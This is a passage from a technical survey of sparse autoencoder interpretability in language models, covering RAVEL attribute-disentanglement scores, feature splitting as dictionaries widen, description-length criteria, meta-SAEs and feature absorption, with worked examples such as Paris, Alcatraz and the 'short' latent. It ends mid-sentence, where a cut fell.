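A further choice concerns the reconstruction error, the part of the state that the dictionary fails to capture. In other tests, they add it back after changing the latents, so that the only difference from the original state is the change they made:

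$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \sum_{i \in S} (f_i^{\text{source}} - f_i^{\text{base}})\, d_i$$

The RAVEL evaluation leaves out the error, because including it often lowered the Disentangle score by about 0.02 and lowered Cause as well. This would happen if the error at "Paris" still contained some information about France, which would counteract the swap.

At an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka dictionaries, which learn to reconstruct the state at several widths at once, scored best, and standard ReLU dictionaries scored worst. Reconstruction quality at a given sparsity was a poor predictor of results on tests like this one, since the Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed slightly worse than several others.

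RAVEL scores rose with L0, and the best came at an L0 above 400, outside the range of 20 to 200 that most researchers use. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that when a dictionary can use only a few latents per token, it has to combine several concepts in one latent. A single latent for "French-speaking European city" would then replace three, and no swap could change the language alone. Poor reconstruction could also lower the scores, because sparser dictionaries usually reconstruct less well and the test omits the error. It is probably not the main cause, since adding the error back did not raise the score.

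As width increased from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, most designs did worse on the group of tests for whether concepts are separate, which includes RAVEL. Only the Matryoshka dictionaries improved. The effect on RAVEL itself is less certain, because the examples that Karvonen and colleagues discuss are other tests in the group. They suspect that wider dictionaries do worse because they split a concept into too many latents. Dictionaries of all widths were also trained on the same 500 million tokens, which may have left the widest ones less fully trained.

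### Results since then

Comparisons since 2025 have continued to favour supervised methods. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of finding the part of a state that represents a given variable. DAS did best, and sparse dictionary latents were no better than neurons. The benchmark includes RAVEL's questions about the country, continent and language of cities, but this conclusion covers all its tasks together.

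*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a later competition based on MIB. The one team that entered this part of the competition improved on earlier results with low-dimensional and non-linear projections of the state. If some attributes lie along curves, a dictionary that adds up straight directions will have trouble isolating them. But a more flexible method can also find a separation that the model doesn't use, so the gains don't prove that the model stores facts this way.

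Most of these methods also require choosing where in the model to look. *HyperDAS* (2025) uses a second network to automate part of this search, whereas earlier methods had to try every layer and token. The choice of token matters because all the dictionary tests above swap latents at the last token of the name. In GPT-2 small, even DAS scores fall after layer 7, which Chaudhary and Geiger attribute to the model moving information about the city to other tokens.

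*C²R* (2026) tested a training penalty that reduces feature splitting and absorption in unsupervised dictionaries. A dictionary trained with the penalty scored about the same on RAVEL as an otherwise identical one trained without it, so reducing these two problems was not enough to separate attributes better.

The scores of 60.1 for MDAS on Llama 2, 0.87 on SAEBench and 94–96 for DAS on GPT-2 small cannot be ranked against each other, because they come from different models, attributes and sets of entities. Only comparisons within one study show how far a dictionary falls short.

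### What a poor score can mean

A dictionary can score badly on RAVEL for at least five reasons, and existing experiments distinguish some of them better than others.

A dictionary may fail to separate two attributes because the model itself does not represent them separately. A supervised method can test this, because success by any method shows that separate directions exist. DAS separated country from continent in GPT-2 small, so the poor scores there are due to the dictionaries or to how the researchers chose latents. For country and language in Llama 2, every supervised method did poorly, so a dictionary's failure on that pair is weak evidence against the dictionary.

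The facts may be in the part of the state that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Chaudhary and Geiger tested this by running the model on the reconstruction without a swap. At layer 1, the OpenAI dictionary's reconstruction preserved 95% accuracy, so lost information can't explain why its score was more than 20 points below that of DAS. The Bloom dictionary's reconstruction preserved only about half, which probably accounts for much of its low score. With the second Apollo dictionary at layer 1, accuracy from the reconstruction was 1%, yet after a country swap the model gave the wanted country on 86% of prompts. These two results are hard to reconcile, and at least one may reflect a problem with the experiment.

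If each attribute is spread over many latents, adding more latents to $S$ should raise Cause without lowering Iso much. Huang and colleagues varied the size of the set from about 1% to 50% of the available units and found that, across methods, larger sets generally raised Cause and lowered Iso. This suggests that the added latents each carry several attributes. The same pattern could appear if the classifier added the wrong latents first. A high score doesn't rule out spreading because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, changing a few important latents can be enough to change the answer. They therefore recommend setting latents to zero to test whether a small group contains the whole concept.

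The method may have chosen the wrong latents. SAEBench uses a better method than the original benchmark, but also different models and dictionaries, so comparing their results can't show how much the selection method matters. Running the classifier and the mask on the same dictionary would isolate its effect.

Finally, the dictionary may have no latents for single attributes. Its latents could instead represent whole entities, or groups such as "French city" that also imply a language and a continent. If the country set in Llama 2 consisted mainly of latents for individual cities, it should have worked much less well on unseen cities than on familiar ones. Its Cause score was 70.0% on the version of RAVEL with unseen cities and 75.4% on the version with familiar cities and new prompts, so most of the useful latents were probably shared between cities. A more direct check would be to list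 the cities on which each latent in the set fires, then swap the latents one at a time.

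## How entity latents split and combine as the dictionary grows

Whether "Paris" activates a latent for Paris, one for French cities or one for cities in general depends partly on how many latents the dictionary has. Templeton and colleagues followed one group of related latents through their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. They started from the Golden Gate Bridge latent and looked at the latents whose decoder directions had the highest cosine similarity with it:

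| Width | Alive latents | San Francisco latents | Earthquake latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 million | 1.0 million | 1 | None |
| About 4 million | 2.7 million | 2 | A group |
| About 34 million | 12 million | 11 | A group |

The number of San Francisco latents grew roughly in proportion to the number of alive latents, although one neighbourhood isn't enough to tell whether this is typical. The earthquake latents have no counterpart in the smallest dictionary, where even the nearest latents seem unrelated to earthquakes.

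The table shows that a wider dictionary can split a latent into more specific ones, as with San Francisco, or add a concept that the smaller dictionary missed, as with earthquakes. A wider dictionary can also combine concepts, for example by using one latent for "French city" where a smaller one uses separate latents for "French" and "city". In the list of latents at a name, splitting replaces an entry with a more specific one, adding a concept makes the list longer, and combining makes it shorter.

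Bricken and colleagues introduced the term "feature splitting" in their work on a small one-layer model. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Their dictionary of 4,096 latents had three. One fires mostly on letters, one fires mostly on digits, and the third fires on base64 strings that decode to readable text, a distinction the researchers had not expected the model to make. Their dictionary of 16,384 latents had many more base64 latents.

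These splits correspond to differences in what the model predicts. The tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so one digit token rarely follows another, and the digit latent raises the probability of further digits much less than the letter latent does. A split between two San Francisco landmarks would be useful in the same way if the model predicts different words after each.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would find an ideal set of features, and that a smaller dictionary summarizes that set. If so, a narrow dictionary's San Francisco latent would be a coarse summary of the eleven in the wider one. But they also found that some latents split in the next larger dictionary while others merge, so the latents don't form a simple tree.

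### Why splitting lowers the loss

A small example shows what a dictionary gains by splitting. Suppose the state at "Alcatraz" has two parts at right angles. One has length 8 and points in a direction that all San Francisco places share, and the other has length 6 and is specific to Alcatraz. The whole state then has length 10, because $8^2 + 6^2 = 10^2$. With an L1 penalty, $\lambda = 1$ and decoder directions of length one, three possible dictionaries compare as follows (ignoring the slight shrinking of activations that an L1 penalty causes):

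| Latents available | Activations | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 8 | 36 | 8 | 44 |
| San Francisco, and the part specific to Alcatraz | 8 and 6 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Alcatraz as a whole | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The Alcatraz latent in the last row has the lowest loss because its direction already contains the San Francisco direction. The order is the same under the count penalty, with losses of 37, 2 and 1. With this Alcatraz latent, the San Francisco latent has nothing to add at "Alcatraz", and this is where feature absorption starts.

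Splitting reduces the loss less when the members of a group differ little. If the part specific to Alcatraz had length 0.5 instead of 6, the San Francisco latent alone would give a loss of 8.25, and an Alcatraz latent would give 8.02. This reduction is so small that almost any other use of the latent would be better.

The number of available latents therefore limits splitting, and the benefit of adding a latent depends on how often its concept appears. If "Alcatraz" appears once in 10 million tokens, giving it a latent lowers the loss by 34 each time, or 3.4 per million tokens. If an earthquake direction of length 5 appears once per million tokens and has no latent, adding one replaces a squared error of 25 with a penalty of 5, which lowers the loss by 20 per million tokens. With only one latent to spare, training should assign it to earthquakes, which fits the finding that common concepts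 get latents first.

A dictionary with spare latents can keep splitting them after the splits stop being meaningful. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary". They trained dictionaries on activations from these sentences alone. At one attention head, the model represents which of the two names comes first, which has only two possible values. The dictionaries consistently used ten or more latents for it, each firing on a small and mostly separate set of sentences with no clear meaning in common.

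Makelov and colleagues tested whether overfitting caused this splitting. The split latents were more similar across random seeds and across training sets than chance would predict, so randomness in training is not the whole explanation. The researchers then built artificial activations from two round clouds of points, for which the ideal dictionary would seem to have two latents. A wide dictionary with suitable random directions had a lower loss than the two-latent one for any strength of the L1 penalty, even with unlimited training data. Presumably, with many directions, some latent lies closer to each point than the centre of its cloud does.

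The state at "Paris" also varies from sentence to sentence, so by the same argument a wide enough dictionary could learn several Paris latents whose differences a reader could not name. Makelov and colleagues note that this is not necessarily a failure of the dictionary, since the two-valued fact may not be part of the sparsest description of the model's state.

### Counting bits instead of latents

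A rule for telling useful splits from useless ones would have to charge something for the extra latents. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose one that treats a dictionary as a code for sending states to another person. For each active latent, the sender has to transmit which latent it is and how strongly it fires. If a dictionary has $D$ latents and each activation takes $B$ bits, the description length ($DL$) of one state is at most about

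$$DL \lesssim L_0 \,(B + \log_2 D)$$

For a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per activation, this gives about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the state's 768 numbers directly would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one latent for every possible input of 128 tokens would have an L0 of 1, but naming the active latent would take about 1,999 bits, for a total of about 2,006, which is still more than the 25,000-latent dictionary needs. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits, apparently because they multiply 1,999 by the 7 bits instead of adding them.) The comparison somewhat favours the 25,000-latent dictionary, because it reconstructs the state imperfectly and the other two methods lose nothing.

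By this measure, doubling the width adds one bit for each active latent. For the 25,000-latent dictionary, doubling reduces the total number of bits only if L0 falls from 65 to about 62 with the same reconstruction error.

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the same idea to a single pair of concepts. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be how often concepts A and B are present, and $p_{AB}$ how often both are. A dictionary can have one latent for each concept, or it can have a latent for the combination plus latents for "A without B" and "B without A". The two choices reconstruct the state equally well. Their costs are:

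| | L0 | Description length |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | $p_A + p_B$ | $H(p_A) + H(p_B)$ |
| With a latent for the combination | $p_A + p_B - p_{AB}$ | $H(p_A - p_{AB}) + H(p_B - p_{AB}) + H(p_{AB})$ |

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to report whether something with probability $p$ has happened. The combined latent always lowers L0, but it doesn't always shorten the description. For example, suppose that 10% of the names in a text are cities and 10% are in France:

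| Share of names that are both | L0, separate | L0, combined | Bits, separate | Bits, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (what chance would give) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

Adding a "French city" latent lowers the sparsity penalty in both rows, but it lowers the description length only in the second, where the two properties usually occur together. When both concepts are rare and seldom coincide, the formulas reduce to the condition $p_{AB} > e\, p_A\, p_B$, so adding the latent shortens the description if the combination occurs more than about 2.7 times as often as it would by chance.

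The criterion can also favour keeping a general latent alongside a specific one. Suppose a code first specifies whether something is an animal and then, only for animals, whether it is a bird. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that this code always takes fewer bits than separate latents for "bird" and "other animal", even though it uses two active latents for every bird, an arrangement that a sparsity penalty never rewards.

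They tested the criterion on images of handwritten digits. Among dictionaries with the same reconstruction error, the one with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that several digits share. Sparser dictionaries had latents that looked like whole digits, and denser ones had latents for small fragments. They have not used the criterion to choose between dictionaries for a language model. As proposed, it also requires training many dictionaries and comparing them afterwards, because description length is not part of the training loss.

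### Moving latents between dictionaries

The neighbourhood around San Francisco is a single example, chosen by hand. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed a method called stitching, which sorts all the latents of a wider dictionary into old and new. They used eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and two from Gemma Scope for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with widths of 16,384 and 32,768.

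One method compares each latent in the wider dictionary with the most similar decoder direction in the narrower one. Latents whose cosine similarity falls below a threshold are called novel and added to the narrower dictionary. Adding them usually reduced the reconstruction error, which suggests that they carried information the narrower dictionary lacked. Adding a latent above the threshold usually increased the error, because the dictionary then described the same thing twice. The method therefore uses these latents to replace the similar ones in the narrower dictionary.

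Leask and colleagues chose thresholds of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma, based on where the effect on the error changed sign. In GPT-2, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary (43%) were novel compared with the smallest. Adding them to the smallest dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. One novel latent fires on the phrase "make sure" and had no close match among the smallest dictionary's 768 latents. The smallest dictionary's error was 0.59 higher on tokens where this latent fires than on other tokens, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher.

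Two training runs never give exactly the same dictionary, so some latents would count as novel even at the same width. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents had a match above 0.7 in another dictionary of the same width, which leaves about 6% that would count as novel. Most of the 43% therefore seems to come from the extra latents.

Swapping in the remaining latents lowered L0 on average, as expected from splitting and combining. The effect on reconstruction error is less clear, because Leask and colleagues report both that the swaps improved reconstruction on average between one dictionary and the next and that swapping a group generally increased the error. Both could be true if a few swaps reduced the error by a large amount.

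They conclude that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. The widest is probably incomplete too, since the error was still falling at that size. From 3,072 to 98,304 latents, L0 stayed between 42 and 44 while the error fell from 1.89 to 1.14. Splitting and combining free up some of the active latents at each token, and in the wider dictionaries these seem to describe more of the state.

The distinction between a split latent and a new concept is less sharp than the thresholds suggest. In the Alcatraz example, the latent has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the San Francisco latent, so it would count as a refinement. If the part specific to Alcatraz had length 8 and the shared part length 6, the similarity would be 0.6, and the latent would be novel by the GPT-2 threshold but a refinement by the Gemma one. An entity latent's direction usually includes a component for its category, and whether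 the latent counts as new depends on the relative size of that component.

A wider dictionary doesn't always add the concept a researcher is looking for. At the attention head that Makelov and colleagues studied, the state contains both the name of the person receiving the gift and the name of the giver, and the model uses both. They counted how many names had a latent with an F1 score of at least 0.5. At the sparsity setting that worked best, the results were:

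| Width | Recipient names with a latent | Giver names with a latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 81% | 5% |
| 2,048 | 82% | 5% |
| 4,096 | 84% | 9% |
| 8,192 | 85% | 10% |

The vectors for the recipient names are slightly longer than those for the giver names. When Makelov and colleagues weakened the recipient's part of the state, the dictionaries learned more latents for the giver. A name that is weakly represented at some point in the model may therefore lack a latent, even if the name is common and the dictionary is wide. This experiment used first names in artificial sentences, at the end of the prompt, so the effect could differ at the subject token of a famous name.

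### Latents that combine concepts

In the stitching experiment, some latents in the wider dictionaries were similar to several latents in the narrower one. This suggests merging, because a simple split would link one latent in the narrower dictionary to several in the wider one. Leask and colleagues explain merging with an example of coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents an object's colour (red, green or blue) and its shape (circle, square or triangle). A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary with nine can have one for each coloured shape, so a blue square activates only one. Both describe the objects perfectly, so the larger dictionary adds no information about colour or shape, but a sparsity penalty favours it because it activates fewer latents.

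As the number of concepts grows, a dictionary needs many more latents to represent every combination of concepts than to represent each concept separately. For 50 countries and 10 types of place, it would need 500 latents instead of 60. Makelov and colleagues estimate that about 100,000 latents would be enough to give every combination of recipient, giver and word order in their sentences its own latent. Each sentence would then need only one active latent, but a researcher could not change the recipient without also changing the giver and the order.

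A combined latent, such as one for "blue square", can have as clear a label and as high a precision as a latent for "blue". The texts on which a latent fires therefore do not show whether it could be broken down further.

### Taking an entity latent apart

To look for combined latents directly, Leask and colleagues trained a sparse dictionary, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of another dictionary's latents. The meta-SAE reconstructs each direction from a few of its own, called meta-latents. They trained one with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 latents of one of their GPT-2 dictionaries, and about four meta-latents were active for each latent. Because there are so few meta-latents, each has to help reconstruct many latents.

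They labelled the meta-latents with a language model, GPT-4o-mini, and gave these examples:

| Latent | Meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Famous people; science and scientists; German; astronomy; electricity; an initial capital E |
| Rugby | Sport; Ireland; leagues and other sporting activity; an initial "R" |
| Android (the operating system) | Operating systems; mobile phones; cities in California |

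The Einstein latent has the same kinds of parts as the list for "Bridge". "Science and scientists" and "famous people" are close to categories, "German" is an attribute, and the capital E is a property of the word itself. One latent therefore seems to contain most of what an ideal list would show separately. The LeBron James latent may similarly include his team and home town.

To check the labels, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of the meta-latents active for a latent and asked it to pick that latent's description from five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, against 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar width (3,072 latents). Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from an ordinary dictionary, and retraining only the encoder, made the reconstruction slightly worse. Leask and colleagues conclude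 that latents in wide dictionaries are often combinations of latents in narrower ones.

This could mean that entity latents are bundles of attributes rather than basic units. If so, steering with the Einstein direction would also push the model towards German and astronomy. However, the parts in the table don't uniquely identify Einstein. Apart from the initial letter, they also fit Max Planck, another famous German physicist, so a latent containing only those parts would fire on him too. On average, the meta-SAE explained about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the information specific to an entity may lie in the remaining 45%.

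The description-length criterion also gives an entity like Einstein its own latent. Suppose that "scientist", "German", "famous" and "astronomy" each apply to one name in a thousand. If they were independent, all four would apply to about one name in a trillion. Text mentions Einstein far more often than that, so a single latent for the combination saves bits. Levinson (2026) argues in *MetaSAEs* for latents that can't be broken down, but concedes that Einstein may still be a good use of a dictionary element.

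Breaking down a latent's direction also doesn't show how the model uses it. In Qwen2.5-7B, activating a single neuron made the model recall facts about some famous entities, so the model seems to treat each of them as a unit at some point. The Einstein latent comes from GPT-2 small, and no one has done the same test on it.

The Einstein latent may not respond only to Einstein. If the frequency threshold from Claude 3 Sonnet applied to GPT-2, a name would need to appear about once in 49,000 tokens to have an even chance of a latent in this dictionary, and Einstein's name is probably rarer than that. Either the threshold is different for GPT-2, or the latent also fires on other scientists and some of its parts describe them too.

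### Training against latents that come apart

A meta-SAE can show that a latent is a combination, but it does so after training has finished. Levinson trains the two dictionaries together, so that the main dictionary pays a penalty for latents that the small one can rebuild. If $d_i$ is a latent's decoder direction and $\hat{d}_i$ is the small dictionary's reconstruction of it, the penalty for that latent is

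$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat{d}_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

and the main dictionary's loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda_2 \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

where $n$ is the number of latents, $\lambda_2$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\sigma^2$ sets how quickly it falls as the reconstruction gets worse. For a direction of length one and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the penalty is 1 if the small dictionary rebuilds the direction exactly. It is 0.64 if the squared error is 0.45, and 0.37 if the small dictionary captures nothing. Training alternates between ten steps for the main dictionary and five for the small one, which keeps learning to rebuild the new directions.

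In the Alcatraz example, the penalty would count against a latent that contains the whole San Francisco direction. The dictionary could instead keep a San Francisco latent and use a separate latent for only what is specific to Alcatraz. Describing Alcatraz would then take two latents instead of one, but each would have a simpler meaning.

Levinson tested the method on layer 20 of GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents in the main dictionary, 1,800 in the small one and an L0 of 64. Relative to a dictionary trained without the penalty, the best setting gave these results:

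| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Average strength of correlation between the firing of two latents | −7.5% |
| How well a language model's description of a latent predicts its activations | +7.6% |
| Reconstruction error | +9.3% |

The gains are small. The score for descriptions rose from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it was higher for only 51.6% of matched pairs of latents. A stronger penalty, with $\lambda_2 = 1$, increased the correlation instead of reducing it.

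The 7.5% figure also depends on which ordinary dictionary serves as the baseline. The baseline had an average correlation of 0.00227, but Levinson reports about 0.00215 for four other dictionaries trained without the penalty. Compared with those, the reduction would be only about 2%, unless Levinson measured the four differently. Levinson also tried the method on Gemma 2 9B, where the same setting improved the descriptions by 8.6% but had a mixed effect on correlations. He calls these results tentative because training had not finished.

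Most of his examples are words with several meanings. Without the penalty, one latent for "cookies" in Gemma covered both the food and the files that websites store. With it, one latent covered the food and two covered the files. In GPT-2 large, a latent for "too" split into one for "too hot" and one for "me too". The penalty seems to have caused splitting here, which differs from breaking an Einstein latent into "German" and "scientist".

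Names can also be ambiguous. "Paris" can be a city or a Trojan prince, but none of Levinson's examples involves a person or a place. Shin and Kim's latent for "Ajax", which fires on the football club, the warship and the Greek hero, would be a good test. If the method works on names as it did on "cookies", training with the penalty should give each of the three its own latent.

### Separate concepts or parts of a surface

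So far, each of the eleven San Francisco latents has counted as a separate concept, but they could also be arbitrary pieces of something continuous. If they are separate concepts, such as landmarks, the city has a limited number of them and splitting should eventually stop. If they are more like regions of a map, splitting could continue indefinitely.

Leask and colleagues cite earlier work by Engels and colleagues, who found a cluster of GPT-2 latents whose reconstructions of the states at weekday names form a circle. Because activations can't be negative, a dictionary needs at least three directions to cover the plane containing that circle. Suppose the three are evenly spaced and a day lies halfway between two of them. Rebuilding a state of length one for that day takes an activation of 1 from each of those two, for an L1 penalty of 2. A latent for the day itself would reduce the penalty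 to 1. A wider dictionary would therefore tend to give each day its own latent, and someone reading the seven labels would not see that the days form a circle.

Splitting has a natural end for the seven days of the week, but not for a continuous quantity such as latitude. Leask and colleagues cite Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that linear probes can predict geographical information from a language model's activations. A dictionary could represent places partly by location, with each latent covering a small area. If so, the number of these latents would keep growing with the dictionary's width, and the boundaries between them would be largely arbitrary.

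Co-firing alone cannot show whether latents represent separate entities or parts of one subspace. Latents for parts of one subspace could fire in mixtures, as the three directions for weekdays would, while latents for separate landmarks should rarely fire on the same token. But latents for small regions of a continuous surface would also rarely fire together. The split latents that Makelov and colleagues found fired on mostly separate sets of sentences and still had no clear meaning.

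Training several dictionaries with different seeds gives better evidence, because arbitrary boundaries should move between runs. The unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 fit this pattern, since they covered much the same subspace in each run. However, the meaningless splits that Makelov and colleagues found were somewhat similar across seeds, so a latent that recurs does not always represent a separate concept.

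Entities are probably discrete, like the days of the week, rather than continuous, like latitude. A state halfway between Alcatraz and the Presidio, for example, would not describe any place. Splits within a single entity are more likely to be arbitrary. Mentions of Paris in travel writing, news and history blend into one another, so a dictionary wide enough to have several Paris latents could divide them almost anywhere.

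## How entity latents absorb category latents

A dictionary with a latent for Paris and another for cities may use only the Paris latent on "Paris", just as the Alcatraz latent made the San Francisco latent redundant. The city latent then fires on most cities but not on Paris. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

### The arithmetic for one city

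Let $c$ be the direction that the model uses for "is a city" and $p$ the direction for whatever is specific to Paris. Both have length one, and they are at right angles. The state at "Paris" is $c + p$. The state at "Lagos" is $c + l$, where $l$ is specific to Lagos and at right angles to the other two. Two arrangements of latents reconstruct the state at "Paris" exactly:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
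|---|---|---|
| City latent, encoder | $c$ | $c - p$ |
| City latent, decoder | $c$ | $c$ |
| Paris latent, encoder | $p$ | $p$ |
| Paris latent, decoder | $p$ | $c + p$ |
| City latent's activation on "Lagos" | 1 | 1 |
| City latent's activation on "Paris" | 1 | $(c - p) \cdot (c + p) = 0$ |
| Latents that fire on "Paris" | 2 | 1 |
| L1 penalty on "Paris" | 2 | $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ |

Absorption lowers both the count penalty and the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction error, so it can't be detected from the error.

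Feature splitting leaves no general city latent, whereas absorption leaves one that still fires on most cities. Its decoder is exactly the city direction, and the texts that activate it most strongly are all about cities, so only a list of the cities it misses would show that its label is wrong. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, describes absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the specific categories is "none of the others". In this example, the city latent has become a latent for cities that have no latent of their own.

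Absorption reduces the L1 penalty more when more general concepts apply to a name. Paris, for example, is a city, a capital and in France. If Paris itself and each of these three concepts have their own direction of length one, all at right angles to each other, four separate latents have an L1 penalty of 4, while a single Paris latent that includes all four directions has a penalty of $\sqrt{4} = 2$. An entity latent should therefore tend to absorb several attributes at once, and the LeBron James latent may be an example.

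Chanin and colleagues prove that training can move from separate latents to absorption gradually, with the loss falling all the way. Let $\delta$ run from 0 (separate latents) to 1 (full absorption), with a city encoder of $c - \delta p$ and a Paris decoder of $p + \delta c$. On "Paris", the city latent's activation is $1 - \delta$ and the Paris latent's is 1, so the reconstruction is

$$(1 - \delta)\,c + (p + \delta c) = c + p$$

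for every value of $\delta$. The summed activation is $2 - \delta$. If $P$ is the share of tokens that mention Paris, each small increase in $\delta$ lowers the average penalty by $P$ times that increase. This version of the penalty leaves out the length of the decoder direction, which grows with $\delta$. Including it gives a penalty of $(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$ on "Paris", which still falls throughout, from 2 through 1.62 at the halfway point to 1.41.

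### The toy model

To test whether training finds this solution, Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations from four features, each with its own direction in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was present in 25% of samples and the other three in 5% each. They trained a dictionary with four latents and an L1 penalty. When the features appeared independently, each latent matched one feature perfectly.

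They then changed the data so that feature 1, still present in 5% of samples, appeared only alongside feature 0, as Paris appears only where a city does. The latent for feature 0 now fired only when feature 1 was absent, and the decoder direction of the latent for feature 1 became the sum of the two feature directions. The latents for the other two features did not change. The dictionary had exactly as many latents as there were features, so a shortage of latents did not cause the absorption.

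In this model every feature always has the same strength. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of feature 0 vary a little, its latent no longer went completely silent:

| Strength of the general feature | Strength of the specific feature | Activation of the general latent | Activation of the specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
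| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

In partial absorption, the entity latent adds the entity and category directions in a fixed proportion, so it cannot match changes in their relative strength. The category latent then fires weakly to make up the difference. For example, a city latent might fire on "Paris" at a fifth of its usual strength.

Partial absorption also occurred when the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time. The general latent's activation was then 0.67 when both features were present and 1.00 when the general feature was alone. By analogy, absorption should be weaker for ambiguous names. "Paris" sometimes means the Trojan prince, and a latent that fires on both meanings can't include the whole city direction without making an error on the prince.

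Dictionaries without an L1 penalty absorb features too. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK dictionary, which keeps a fixed number of latents per sample on average, on data with 12 features. Ten features were each present in 15% of samples, the general feature in 40%, and the specific feature in 60% of the samples containing the general feature. The average sample therefore contained $1.5 + 0.4 + 0.24 = 2.14$ features, but the dictionary could use an average of only two latents per sample. Absorption reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.9. The dictionary showed clear absorption, presumably because this left more latents for reconstructing other features.

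### The latent that misses "short"

Measuring absorption in a language model requires a category whose members are all known. Chanin and colleagues used the first letters of words, because a word's spelling determines its label. The measurements described here, and most of those published since, are about letters, and it is an assumption that they carry over to cities or people.

Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B with a few example words and their first letters, such as "tartan" and T, followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. For each letter, they trained a probe on the model's state at the new word and compared it with the best single latent for that letter in each Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The probes did better than the latents in every dictionary. Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries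 with a low L0, while they tended to have low precision and high recall in those with a high L0.

One dictionary at layer 3, with an L0 of 59, has a latent for "starts with S" whose F1 score is 0.81. The latent doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Another latent, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT", fires instead.

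Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model gets the letter from the "short" latent. They scored each answer by the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25. Ablating the "short" latent lowered this score by more than 6, while no other latent's effect came close to 0.5. The score could drop even if the latent didn't contain the letter, because the model might need to know the word to spell it. They therefore removed the component along the probe's direction from the latent and repeated the ablation. This time ablating it had no significant effect, so the model was relying on the latent's "starts with S" component.

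The category component of an entity latent is easy to overlook. In the arithmetic for Paris, the absorbing latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the city direction, but the similarity can be much lower. The "short" latent has a similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main S latent's. It still adds a similar amount of the S direction to the state because it fires about five times as strongly. A Paris latent could likewise add the whole city direction while having a very low cosine similarity with it.

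### From one word to an absorption rate

To count such cases automatically, Chanin and colleagues use four steps:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. Start with the best one, and add another if it raises the F1 score of a probe on the chosen latents by more than 0.03. This covers harmless splits, such as separate latents for capital and lowercase L.
2. List the words that the ordinary probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
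3. Estimate the effect of ablating each active latent on those words.
4. Count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. Each threshold is roughly the middle of a range that gives similar results, such as 0.5 to 3.0 for the required lead in ablation effect.

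Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones and those they trained themselves for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, some of which were TopK dictionaries. Wider dictionaries and those with a lower L0 absorbed more. Wider dictionaries have more specific latents that can take over a general direction, and a low L0 increases the benefit of using one latent instead of two. The absorption rate showed no clear pattern across layers, and the letters absorbed varied widely between dictionaries.

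The absorption count is probably too low. It misses words where two or more latents share the absorption and words where the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by about layer 18 attention has moved information about the letter from the word to the end of the prompt. Ablating a latent at the word then has no effect, whether or not the latent has absorbed anything. A version of this count for names would probably have a similar limit, since two of the heads that Ferrando and colleagues studied, in layers 18 and 20 of the same model, carry attributes away from the name.

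SAEBench includes a revised measure that avoids these problems. Karvonen and colleagues replaced the ablation with a projection onto the probe's direction. For a word that the probe classifies correctly, let $q$ be the probe's direction, with length one. Let $M$ be the amount that the main latents add along $q$, and $A$ the amount that other latents add:

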